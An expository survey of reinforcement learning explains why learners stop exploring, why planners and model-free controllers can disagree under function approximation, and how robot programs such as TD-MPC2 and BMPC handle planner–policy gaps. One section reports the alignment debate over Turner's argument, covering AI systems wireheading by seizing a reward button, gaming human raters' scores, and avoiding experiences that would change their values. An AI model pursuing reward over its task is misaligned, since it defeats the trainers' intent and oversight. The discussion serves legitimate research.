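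An agent may stop trying an option because gathering information reduces reward now and brings gains later, when reward counts for less. Suppose the agent believes that the lever gives either 1 on every press or nothing at all, while the chain gives 0.5. One press would show which is true. If the lever is bad, the agent loses 0.5 once. If it is good, the agent gains 0.5 on this trial and every later one, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.9. The press is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a good lever is above 1 in 11. When γ is 0.99, the threshold drops to 1 in 101, so a more patient agent gives up later, but any agent that discounts the future has a threshold below which it stops pressing.

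If outcomes are noisy, a run of bad luck can push the agent's belief in a good option below its threshold. The agent then stops trying the option, so it gets no new evidence that could raise its belief. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) also traces this failure to discounting. An agent that explores optimally may therefore break the third premise of the convergence argument on purpose, because endless exploration would lower its expected reward.

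A learner can try an option forever and learn nothing from it. Harrison and colleagues studied a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1 both formulas give one half, so sales at that price don't help the seller identify the curve. A seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue under current beliefs will charge exactly 1 when the second curve seems twice as likely as the first. Since sales at that price leave those beliefs unchanged, the seller will keep charging 1 forever. The best price is actually 0.78 or 1.33, depending on the curve, so the seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of the possible revenue.

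Harrison and colleagues show that prices can drift to such a point and stay there. They credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that this can happen even to a seller who follows the best discounted policy. A seller can prevent this by always keeping some distance from uninformative prices, and will then find the true curve exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the simple rule lose only a bounded amount in total, however long the selling goes on.

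Slivkins and colleagues worked out when a greedy learner escapes from a worse option, for learners that know in advance which combinations of rewards are possible. If the learner knows that two arms' average rewards add up to 1 and finds that one averages 0.3, it can infer that the other averages 0.7 and switch without exploring. The rewards of the lever and the chain are not linked in this way, so knowing that the chain's reward is 0.5 doesn't tell the learner whether the lever is worthless or good. Slivkins and colleagues call the world with the worthless lever a decoy, because the chain is the best choice there and pulling it can never rule that world out.

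They prove that if a decoy exists and the learner starts by trying each arm once, it has some chance of staying with the wrong arm forever. If no decoy exists, the average loss per trial shrinks to zero for a greedy learner and for almost any reasonable learner. The result covers finite sets of possible worlds, including tasks with several steps. The guaranteed chance of getting stuck can be very small, so the theorem shows that permanent failure is possible, but not that it is common.

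*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines mathematically whether a little exploration by each of many users adds up. In its model, a series of people each make a few choices between two options, seeing the results of everyone before them. Each person may explore, but only to improve their own later choices. Trying an option subtracts a small amount from the person's reward, and people can skip a turn.

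For any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive chance that the whole series of people tries the better option only a finite number of times. This holds whether people care about the total of their rewards, the best one or the worst one. The same reasoning would apply to a controller that explores only to benefit the current episode.

### The hot-stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the "hot stove effect", a bias that arises when learners repeat what has worked. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. People and organisations often avoid risky or new options. Denrell and March show that learning from experience can cause this without the dislike of risk or change that observers usually blame, because a learner drops options that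 look worse at first than they really are.

Suppose a model-free controller with a step size of 0.1 always takes the option it rates higher. One option always gives 0.9, while the other gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The controller's value for the risky option can never exceed 2, so eight zeros in a row are enough to bring it below 0.9. Such a run is certain to come eventually, after 510 tries on average, so every such controller eventually abandons the better option. It never abandons the safe option, because that option always gives 0.9.

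If the model-free controller drops the risky option after several hundred tries, a planner that gives every past outcome equal weight will probably still rate it close to 1. The two controllers then disagree permanently, even though the environment has always been stationary. Suitably shrinking step sizes would make the model-free controller less likely to drop the option, but a greedy learner with such steps can still have an unlucky start, as in the bandit example.

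Denrell and March find that slower, less precise learning and less reliable memory all weaken the bias, because each makes the learner slower to repeat its successes. But such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad, as the model-free controller did in the lever task when its step size was smaller.

Learners can develop this bias without avoiding an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose a poorly rated option less often. They still correct overestimates better than underestimates, because they try an option more often when they overestimate it than when they underestimate it.

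A softmax learner in the lever task behaves this way, and it corrects worse underestimates more slowly. Suppose it is ten times as sensitive to differences in value as the softmax commuter in the first section. If it values the lever at 0.48 and the chain at 0.5, it still presses the lever on 45 per cent of trials, and after the food recovers it needs only about 30 trials to rate the lever higher. If the entries for the lever and the tray have both fallen to 0, it presses the lever about once in 150 trials at first and needs about 860 trials in all.

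### Turner's argument about real agents

In 2022 the condition that a learner must keep trying every option became part of a dispute in AI safety. The dispute was over whether an AI system that learns from reward will come to pursue the reward itself, at the expense of the task the reward was meant to encourage. Such a system might seize the button its trainers use to reward it, a behaviour known as wireheading. Convergence theorems seem to support the worry, because they guarantee that learning under this condition finds the best policy. If pressing the button earns more than doing the task, the best policy is to press the button.

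In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects this use of the theorems with an example about a drug. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding. A planner that keeps updating its whole table of values carries the drug's value back one step at a time, until that value reaches the agent's current state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of a million that is a thousand steps away is worth about 43 now. If the theorems described people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take the drug.

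Most people do not, because they never take the first dose and so never learn its value from experience. Turner adds that an AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build a general agent that explores that way. A general agent therefore need not explore wireheading either, and Turner concludes that the theorems "don't apply even a little".

Turner also suggests that an agent may deliberately avoid some experiences. In a comment under the post, Turner imagines an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee how learning would change it, it may predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries. That would be a loss by its present aims, so it stays out of the maze. It never receives the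 large reward, so the reward never changes its behaviour.

The argument is correct about the theorem, because an agent that can die, or that can decide what to avoid, does not meet the condition that every option be tried endlessly. The agent might still pursue reward for some other reason, and most of the replies focused on that possibility.

### The replies and the later debate

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the agent need not explore anything unusual to learn to pursue reward. For gaps in exploration to teach it to care about the task instead, reward would have to match the task perfectly in everything the agent did experience, which Christiano called an "extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI system whose answers people score. The system can almost always score slightly higher by predicting which answer people will rate highest,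 so the difference between score and quality appears in ordinary training, without any button to discover.

Steve Byrnes defended the importance of exploration but would have softened Turner's claim to say that agents *need not* end up maximising reward. Byrnes pointed out that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head. An agent that first came to want the task done, and then became able to foresee the effects of its own learning, could avoid situations where reward no longer matches doing the task. Richard Ngo added that no deliberate choice is needed, since an agent may pick up other goals before its learning has converged.

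Jacob Cannell objected to the blueberry example. He argued that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it must also be able to predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would then go and get it. He bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry. Turner answered that the example gives conditions under which an agent would avoid the reward, but does not show how often they hold. The disagreement is partly about which controller decides, because an agent that chooses by predicted reward takes the blueberry, while one that chooses by values learned from raspberries may not.

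Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that would distinguish the two kinds of agent. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid. Later, in another part of the grid, a machine sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The pattern reflects whether the agent did the task 99 per cent of the time, and is otherwise random. The agent could walk over and set the buttons itself, but a random setting usually gives a very bad reward.

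Steiner expected an agent trained only by small corrections to its behaviour to learn the task and almost never touch the buttons, but expected a sizeable share of planning agents like EfficientZero to learn to set them. Turner's predictions were roughly the same. Neither was reporting results, but both thought that a planner and a model-free learner with the same reward could end up behaving differently because of a lack of exploration.

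Two more replies narrow the argument. Oliver Sourbut agreed that learning cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except when the agent generalises from similar actions, but noted that much of the work on reinforcement learning goes into making agents explore enough. Daniel Filan argued that trained agents do roughly maximise reward in the situations they reached easily during training, and that the doubt concerns other situations. Filan's version seems the most accurate, and on that view "even a little" is too strong. When an agent keeps returning to the same states and trying the alternatives, its values improve much as the theorem describes.

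In 2023 Turner added a note that *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In a later comment, Turner reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had presented the opposite view at an alignment workshop and still disagreed after reading the post. Other writers were still citing the post in 2026. Their post titles reflect both positions, from "Reward IS the Optimization Target" in 2022 to "2025-Era 'Reward Hacking' Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target" in December 2025.

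Turner makes an exception for agents programmed to plan for reward, which he accepts do pursue it. In an agent with two controllers, such a planner can rate the reward button highly without having pressed it, provided its model includes what the button does. A model-free controller that has never pressed the button, and does not generalise to it from other actions, has not learned how much reward it gives. If that controller is in charge, the planner's preference for the button does not affect behaviour, and the agent never gets the experience that would make its two controllers agree.

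## Controllers that see the world through limited features

The convergence argument assumes that a model-free controller stores a separate value for each action in each state. There are far more possible camera images or chess positions than any table could hold, so engineers use function approximation. The controller describes each state by a limited set of numbers, called features, and computes every value from them, often with a neural network. Two states with the same features get the same values, even if different rewards follow them. As a result, the controller can keep trying every action in every state and still never learn the right values.

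### Two states that look alike

Suppose an agent starts each trial in state X or state Y, and X comes up 80 per cent of the time. Pressing a lever earns a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y. Pulling a chain earns 0.5 in either state. The model-free controller's features do not distinguish X from Y, so it learns a single value for the lever. That value approaches 0.8, which is higher than the chain's 0.5, so the controller always presses the lever.

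A planner with the same features has a model with only one state, in which 80 per cent of lever presses are rewarded. It therefore values the lever at 0.8, as the model-free controller does. A planner that can distinguish the states values the lever at 1 in X and 0 in Y. In X its value differs from the model-free controller's, but both press the lever. In Y it pulls the chain while the model-free controller presses the lever.

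More data does not end this conflict, because it only brings the stored value closer to 0.8. Over a million trials, the model-free controller would press the lever in Y about 200,000 times, each time earning 0.5 less than the planner that can tell the states apart. It would average 0.8 per trial, against 0.9 for the planner.

The rule of Daw and colleagues, which gives control to the more certain controller, helps little here. After 1,000 presses, the standard error of the stored value is only about 0.013. The model-free controller cannot distinguish the mixture of two states from a single lever that yields a reward four times in five, so its estimate looks precise.

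Putting the better planner in charge makes the stored value less accurate for Y. The agent then presses the lever only in X, where it always produces a reward, so the entry rises from 0.8 to 1 and the model-free controller overestimates the lever's value in Y by 1. This could not happen with a separate entry for each state, because experience in X would not change the entry for Y.

### One answer from the same features

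The agreement on 0.8 is one case of a theorem that also covers long sequences of steps. The theorem applies to linear value functions, in which the controller multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Learning changes only the weights.

Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room. It has no choices to make, and the controllers only estimate the value of each room. Leaving the left room gives a reward of 0, leaving the right room gives 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the true values are 4.74 for the left room and 5.26 for the right. The controllers have one feature, *x*, which is 1 in the left room and 2 in the right. They estimate a room's value as *wx*, so whatever the weight *w*, the right room's estimate is twice the left's.

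After each step, the model-free controller corrects its weight much as Q-learning corrects an entry:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,x\,\big[\,r + \gamma x' w - x w\,\big]$$

Here *x′* is the feature of the next room. The weight stops moving, on average, when the mean of the correction over all steps is zero. With a bar for a mean, that happens at

$$w = \frac{\overline{xr}}{\overline{x^2} - \gamma\,\overline{xx'}}$$

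The planner fits a linear model to the same steps. One number, *b*, predicts the reward as *bx*, and another, *f*, predicts the next feature as *fx*. The best fits by least squares are

$$b = \overline{xr}\,/\,\overline{x^2} \qquad\qquad f = \overline{xx'}\,/\,\overline{x^2}$$

Looking ahead, the planner adds up the predicted rewards, each discounted by its delay:

$$w = b + \gamma f b + \gamma^2 f^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma f}$$

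Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by the mean of *x*² gives the model-free formula. In the two rooms, *b* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.8, so both controllers arrive at a weight of 1.43. Both therefore value the rooms at 1.43 and 2.86, which is far too low.

Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved the result for any set of features under a fixed policy. They found it surprising, since a model usually makes better use of limited data. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for state-action pairs. If the rows of a matrix *Z* hold the features of each pair, the rows of *Z′* hold the features of the pairs that follow, and *R* lists the rewards, both controllers arrive at

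$$w = (Z^\top Z - \gamma Z^\top Z')^{-1} Z^\top R$$

The proof has the same steps as the single-feature proof, with matrices in place of averages. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) builds another learning algorithm on the same theorem.

Both papers also bound the error in the shared answer. The error in any value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms, the model's error about the reward and the largest weight multiplied by the model's error about the next features. This bound is loose for the two rooms, where it is 21 but the values are off by at most 3.3.

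Both controllers can get exactly the right values even when the model is wrong. Parr and colleagues point out that this happens if the only feature is the true value. With the feature set to 4.74 and 5.26 in the two rooms, the fitted model predicts rewards of about 0.50 and 0.55, although the real rewards are 0 and 1. Its errors in predicting the next feature cancel its errors in predicting the reward.

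The theorem covers evaluating one fixed policy. To improve its policy, an agent can evaluate the current one, switch to the actions rated best, and repeat. Parr and colleagues show that each round of a standard model-free method of this kind gives the exact values of a fitted linear model. They add that the method need not converge to a single policy.

### Where the equality breaks

The linear model in the theorem doesn't make separate predictions for different actions, so it can evaluate only the policy it was fitted for. A planner that compares policies needs a model that includes actions. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) shows that with such a model the equality fails in general, even when both controllers use the same features and data.

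The example has two states, two actions and one feature, which is 0.5 in one state and −0.1 in the other. The controllers evaluate a different policy from the one that collects the data. The model-free learner ends up with a weight of 8.89, while a planner using the best linear model of each action ends up with 0.953. In the state where the feature is 0.5, the learner's value estimate is therefore 4.4 and the planner's is 0.48.

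The difference comes from how each controller weights the records. The planner fits its model of an action mainly to the states where the data-collecting policy tended to take that action. The model-free learner weights each record by how much more or less often the policy being evaluated would have taken the action than the data-collecting policy did. The weighting matters here because a straight line cannot predict the next feature perfectly.

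A more flexible model can remove the disagreement. Wan and colleagues prove that a planner with the best non-linear model reaches the same answer as the model-free controller, provided that the planner simulates each set of features as often as it occurs in the data.

Controllers trained on the same reward can settle on different values when value is a non-linear function of the features. Many planners predict only the average of the next features. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the feature is 0 or one where it is 2. If a state's value equals its feature, the average value is 1, and so is the value at the average feature. If the value is the square of the feature, the average value is 2, but the value at the average feature is 1. In that case, a model-free learner that experiences both outcomes will settle on 2 and the planner will settle on 1.

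A planner's model may also use its limited capacity on the wrong things. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same value updates for the policies and value functions that matter to the agent. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model must come from a restricted set, the one that best predicts the next state may not give the right updates, even if another model in the set would. A small model that tracks passing clouds might predict the next camera image better than one that tracks a food tray, yet be useless for deciding whether to press a lever for food.

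### Weights that grow without limit

The theorem shows that both controllers have the same solution, but it doesn't guarantee that either will reach it. The model-free learner does reach it if the agent learns about its own policy from its own experience. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) proves that in this case, even with redundant features, a solution always exists, the weights approach the set of solutions, and all solutions give the same values.

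This guarantee no longer holds when the data come from another policy. Suppose the records from the two rooms come from an earlier policy that usually left the right room by a different door. The learner uses only the steps that match the routine it is rating, so most of the steps it uses start in the left room.

| Share of records from the left room | Weight that solves the equation | What both controllers do, starting from 0 |
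|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.43 | settle on it |
| 70% | 6 | settle on it |
| 73% | 54 | settle on it, very slowly |
| 73⅓% | none | grow without limit |
| 80% | −2 | grow without limit |

At 80 per cent, *f* is 1.25, so the planner predicts that the feature grows by a quarter with every step. A discount factor of 0.9 is too weak to offset that growth, so the predicted rewards add up to infinity. The model-free weight grows because each step from left to right compares a value of *w* with a target of 1.8*w*, and the correction raises both. Steps from right to left lower the weight, but the records contain too few of them to stop the growth. The solution of −2 would give negative values although no reward is negative, and neither controller approaches it.

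Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gave the best-known example of this failure. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0, which the controller could represent exactly by setting all its weights to 0. The controller estimates values for a policy that always moves to the seventh state, using data from a policy that does so on one step in seven and otherwise jumps to one of the other six. One weight is added once to the values of those six states and twice to the value of the seventh. As in the two rooms, most corrections raise that weight, and the estimated values grow without limit.

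Such failures come from combining function approximation, targets that include the learner's own estimates, and data from another policy, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad." Any two of the three are safe together. Newer methods called gradient temporal-difference learning do not diverge on Baird's example, but Yao notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) that they converge on it very slowly.

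One controller can also converge while the other diverges. Suppose 80 per cent of records again come from the left room, but the right room's feature is −2 instead of 2. The formula gives a weight of −0.12, and the model-free learner converges to it if its steps are small. The planner's *f* is now −1.25. If it plans by repeated sweeps, each sweep overshoots −0.12 and ends up 12.5 per cent further from it, on the other side. A planner that solved the equation directly would get −0.12, so the lasting disagreement comes from the method of calculation.

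Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain this for any number of features. They compare the model-free rule with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly freezes its targets and fits the weights to them completely. With linear features, each round of fitted Q-iteration is the same calculation as one planning sweep through the fitted model. They show that both methods solve the same equations but scale their corrections differently, so either can converge when the other does not.

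They also show that the equations have a solution for every possible reward function unless some combination of features grows in the fitted model by exactly the factor that discounting cancels, as in the fourth row of the table. Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that this doesn't happen, and a small change in the data is enough to restore a solution. But solutions close to that point can be absurd. In the table, the solution is 54 when 73 per cent of the records come from the left room and −26 when 74 per cent do.

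### Choosing actions adds more answers

The controllers discussed so far evaluate a fixed policy that they did not choose. When a learner also chooses the actions, its weights determine its policy, and the policy determines the targets and often the data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon (2000) proved that a version of Sarsa with linear features may oscillate forever, although its weights stay within a bounded region. A planner whose policy has settled could therefore alternate between agreeing and conflicting with this learner indefinitely.

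*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes another problem with Q-learning, called delusional bias. In its example, four states are in a row, and in each the agent can stop or move on. Stopping in the first state gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10 per cent chance of moving the agent to the fourth. Moving on from the fourth gives 2. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so the best policy is to move on every time, which is worth 2.

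The controller can't express this policy with its two features. One of its weights would have to be positive to rate moving on above stopping in the second state, but negative to do so in the third. The best policy it can express is to stop in the first state and move on in the fourth, for an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning with half of its actions random instead settles on stopping in both states, which earns 0.3.

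The "max" in the target causes the failure. When the learner updates the second state, the target uses the value of moving on from the third, which the controller can do only if the weight is negative. But raising the value of moving on from the second state pushes that weight up. The updates conflict and end in a compromise that matches no policy the controller can follow.

Lu and colleagues show that a planner has the same bias even with the true model if it stores its values in limited features. A planner with a full table would move on every time, so it would always conflict with both. Larger networks do not remove the bias, because any approximator of fixed size has some combination of choices that it can't express. Lu and colleagues propose storing each value with the choices it depends on and discarding values whose choices are incompatible. They prove that planning and Q-learning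 then both find the best policy the controller can express, when only the choices are limited and the values are exact.

Q-learning's equation may also have several solutions or none. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives a one-weight example in which a coin toss chooses each training action. The equation has one solution, two or none, depending on the example's parameters. When there are two, a learner whose weight starts on the wrong side of one of them keeps moving away from both.

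Training mostly on the actions that currently look best, with a little randomness, keeps the weights bounded and ensures that at least one solution exists. But Mehta and Meyn construct a world with two states and two actions in which this training has two solutions, even though one of the controller's features is the true value. They ran the learner 500 times from a single starting point chosen to lie between the two solutions. About half of the runs ended at the right answer and the rest at a worse policy. Choosing every action at random would have left only the right solution in this world, but neither way of training is reliable in general.

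Two model-free controllers with the same features and the same reward could therefore end up in lasting conflict through luck alone.

### What has to differ

Apart from such cases, approximation alone does not make controllers conflict. It makes them wrong, and by the theorem, controllers that share features, data and a policy to rate are wrong in the same way. A lasting conflict requires some further difference between them. In X and Y, one controller has a feature that the other lacks; in the example by Wan and colleagues, they weight the records differently; and in the rooms with a feature of −2, they calculate differently.

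Fujimoto and colleagues use this connection to build MR.Q, an agent that has a planner's features but does no planning. It learns features that predict the next state and the reward, as a model would, and then learns its values model-free. With the same settings on 118 tasks, it was competitive with specialised programs and with general ones that plan. Acharjee and Ravindran report similar results for their program on 80 tasks. Both results suggest that much of a model's benefit comes from the features it produces. However, they measure performance and do not show that a planner and a model-free learner would store the same values.

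The theorem no longer covers the programs themselves. To keep training stable, MR.Q predicts the next state without the next action, takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of its own network, and puts a non-linear network on top of the features. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that these changes break the linear relation, but they prove that the network can still express the true values if the features correctly predict both the reward and the next features. X and Y do not meet this condition, because they share features but give different rewards.

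Most agents with two controllers do not share features so deliberately. A robot's planner and its policy may use separate networks, and a chess program searches with the exact rules but stores its values in a network of limited size. Such differences can keep the controllers in conflict however long they train, but a better feature can end the conflict quickly. If the model-free controller gained a feature that separated X from Y, and its new entry for the lever in Y started at 0.8 with a step size of 0.1, five presses there would bring that entry below 0.5.

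## Robots that act by planning while a policy learns from the results

Controllers that learn from the same data can also keep choosing conflicting actions for a long time when only one of them controls the agent. In TD-MPC2, a program for simulated robots, a planner chooses the actions and a model-free controller learns from the results. They share a reward, features and a value estimate, but they would choose very different actions for robots with complicated bodies. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested the program on 104 tasks, such as making a dog run or a robot arm pick up an object. Using the same settings for every task, it outperformed earlier methods.

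### A planner that looks three steps ahead

TD-MPC2 trains several neural networks together. One turns the robot's sensor readings into 512 features. A model predicts the reward and the next features after any action. A value network estimates the total future reward after an action, and a policy network goes straight from the features to an action. At every step the program makes a plan:

1. It collects 512 candidate sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the previous plan.
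2. The model predicts the three rewards of each sequence, and the value network estimates everything after that.
3. The program keeps the 64 best sequences and draws new candidates around their weighted average. It does this six times, or eight for bodies with at least 20 controls.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, and planning starts again.

The score of a sequence is

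$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3\, Q(z_3,\, p(z_3))$$

Here *r₀*, *r₁* and *r₂* are the predicted rewards, *z₃* is the predicted features after three steps, and *p(z₃)* is the action the policy network would take there. With γ at 0.99, the last term keeps 97 per cent of its weight, so almost all of any error in the value network reaches the planner.

The value network learns from stored experience by a rule like Q-learning's, with the target *r* + γ*Q(z′, p(z′))*. Q-learning would use the best next action, but the dog's 38 continuous controls allow too many actions to compare. TD-MPC2 instead uses the policy network's action, and it trains the policy network to choose actions to which the value network assigns high values. These two networks form the model-free controller.

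In the cliff task, Sarsa used the action the agent actually took next. In TD-MPC2 that would be the planner's action, but the value network is trained using the action the policy network would choose. It therefore estimates how much reward the robot would collect if the policy network took over, which does not happen during training.

### How far the planner and the policy drift apart

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, compared the two controllers by running separate tests in which the policy network controlled the robot alone. On Walker Run, which uses a simple two-legged body, the policy network did about as well as the planner. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run it hardly improved, while the planner kept performing well. The researchers also measured how much higher the planner's final plan scored than the policy network's average proposal. This gap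 stayed small on Walker Run but grew throughout training on the other two tasks, whereas under the convergence argument one would expect it to shrink.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found a similar gap on eight tasks from the same benchmark, where the maximum score is 1,000. TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 with the policy network alone.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value network's predictions at the start with the average discounted reward over 100 episodes in which the policy network controlled the robot. The predictions were too high on all four tasks they reported.

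| Task | Controls | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog Trot | 38 | 231% |
| Slide (humanoid with hands) | 61 | 746% |
| Run (humanoid with hands) | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159 per cent means that the value network predicted about 23 times the reward that the policy network collected. The percentage is so high partly because that reward was very small. In Spieler and Behnke's tests on the same Run task, the policy network scored 8 on its own and the planner 136, so even a moderate overestimate would be a huge percentage. To limit overestimation, TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target, but this was not enough here.

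### Why the errors stay uncorrected

Suppose that in some state the policy network would make the humanoid lunge forward. The value network estimates the lunge's value at 9, but the true value is 3 because the robot would fall. The network correctly estimates the value of a careful step at 5. The planner's model predicts the fall, so the planner takes the careful step. Because the robot never lunges, it collects no experience that would lower the estimate of 9.

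The wrong rating still affects learning. When the program updates the action that led to this state, the target includes the rating of the policy network's next action, which contributes 0.99 × 9 = 8.9. This passes the overestimate back one step, and later updates carry it further. The planner also uses the 9 if the state lies at the end of its look-ahead, which can lead it to head for that state. When it gets there, it takes the careful step, which leaves the error in place.

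Without a planner, a model-free agent would try the overrated lunge, fall, and correct its value estimate. The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action, but the planner stops it from trying some of the actions that the value targets depend on. Training pushes the policy network towards highly rated actions, so it is especially likely to settle on one that the value network has overrated.

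Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of six states, two of which end the episode. The numbers in the following version are invented, apart from the reward of 10. The good end state is worth 10, and its stored value is correct. The bad end state is worth 1, but its stored value is 12. An agent that starts on the left must pass through a middle state to reach either end. The middle state before the good end gives no reward, and the one before the bad end gives −5. An agent that starts on the right can reach either end directly.

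The planner adds the known reward along the path to the stored value of the end. Starting from the left, it compares 10 with −5 + 12 = 7, so it goes to the good end and receives 10 every time. It never visits the bad end from there, so the stored value of 12 stays uncorrected. The first time it starts from the right, it compares 10 with 12, goes to the bad end, receives 1 and corrects the 12. An agent that compared only the stored values of the ends would have gone to the bad end on its first attempt from the left, losing some reward but correcting the 12. In this graph, planning only delays the correction until the first start on the right.

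Lin and colleagues argue that in a real task the errors build up faster than chance visits can correct them. They prove a limit on the gap between what the planner and the policy network would earn after each round of training. The gap is at most a multiple of the sum of four quantities:

- the error of the model;
- the amount by which the planner misses the best sequence under its own scoring;
- the gap in the previous round;
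- the value network's error in the previous round.

With γ at 0.99 and a look-ahead of three steps, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous value error by about 13,000. Lin and colleagues concede that the bound is loose, but they still conclude from it that one should expect a large gap. That does not follow, because an upper bound allows a large gap but does not imply one. They also prove that controllers with different total rewards must act differently in some state, but this guarantee is weak too. With γ at 0.99, even the largest possible gap in total reward guarantees a difference of only half a percentage point in how often the controllers choose some actions in some state.

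The experiments are better evidence. A shorter look-ahead makes the bound worse, and with one step the bound multiplies the previous gap by 199. On the humanoid's Run task, the value error with a one-step look-ahead grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With three steps, it grew faster at first and then slowed down. The runs do not show whether the error would eventually have disappeared.

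### Making the policy imitate the planner

In BMPC, Wang and colleagues changed the policy network's training so that it imitates the planner instead of looking for actions that the value network rates highly. The planner's final plan gives an average and a spread for each control, and training moves the policy network's average and spread towards these. Some board-game programs learn from their own search in a similar way. BMPC also computes its value targets by simulating one step with the model and the current policy network, which avoids relying on the old actions in the stored data.

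The stored plans go out of date as the planner improves, and recomputing them all would be too slow. BMPC therefore replans 20 stored moments at every tenth update and stores the new plans. This takes about 0.8 per cent of the planning that a full refresh would need and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the training time.

On the seven hardest dog and humanoid tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a score of 795, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000. To find the source of the improvement, Wang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 an extra policy network that imitated the planner. Performance improved only when they used this network to compute the value targets as well as to propose plans, which supports the view that poor value estimates had limited the planner.

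Spieler and Behnke trained both programs and tested each with and without its planner. The last three tasks in the table are from HumanoidBench, which uses the humanoid with hands.

| Task | TD-MPC2 with planner | TD-MPC2 policy alone | BMPC with planner | BMPC policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
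| Slide | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
| Stair | 100 | 24 | 403 | 208 |
| Balance Hard | 92 | 34 | 81 | 78 |

With imitation, the policy network earned nearly as much reward as the planner on the dog tasks, but only about half as much on Slide and Stair. On eight tasks with a robot arm, the imitator succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the planner it had copied. These figures come from only three training runs per task, so the difference could be luck, but they suggest that the planner is not always better.

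### Keeping the policy near the planner's data

Lin and colleagues let the policy network keep looking for highly rated actions, but penalised it for choosing actions the planner would rarely have taken in the same situation. Their program, TD-M(PC)², differs from TD-MPC2 by fewer than ten lines of code. The penalty starts only once the stored values have risen above a threshold, because an early penalty sometimes kept the robot from finding any good behaviour.

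The change greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks in the first table. On the HumanoidBench movement tasks, the average score after two million steps was more than double TD-MPC2's. On the dog and the simpler humanoid, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the dog. The strength of the penalty made little difference. In tests on two tasks, a version that only copied the planner's stored actions without using the value network did nearly as well as the full program.

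*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) compared the programs on a wider set of tasks, and neither remedy scored highest on every one. On HumanoidBench's Run task, TD-M(PC)² scored 852, against 358 for BMPC and 196 for TD-MPC2, although the TD-MPC2 score came from a shorter training run. On Dog Trot, BMPC led with 953 against 899 for TD-M(PC)². On Balance Hard, where the robot must stay upright on an unstable board, all three scored about 100, far below the benchmark's target of 800.

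Boyalakuntla and colleagues concluded that bringing the policy closer to the planner solves only part of the problem. They extended TD-M(PC)² in three ways. The value targets include several real rewards instead of one, the planner lowers a plan's score when the value networks' estimates of how it ends differ, and the policy network copies actions from successful episodes more strongly. The average on Balance Hard rose from 98 to 387, though results varied widely between runs, and the average on Run fell from 852 to 658. On a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut, the extended program succeeded in 74 per cent of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 61 per cent, but the difference is inconclusive with so few attempts.

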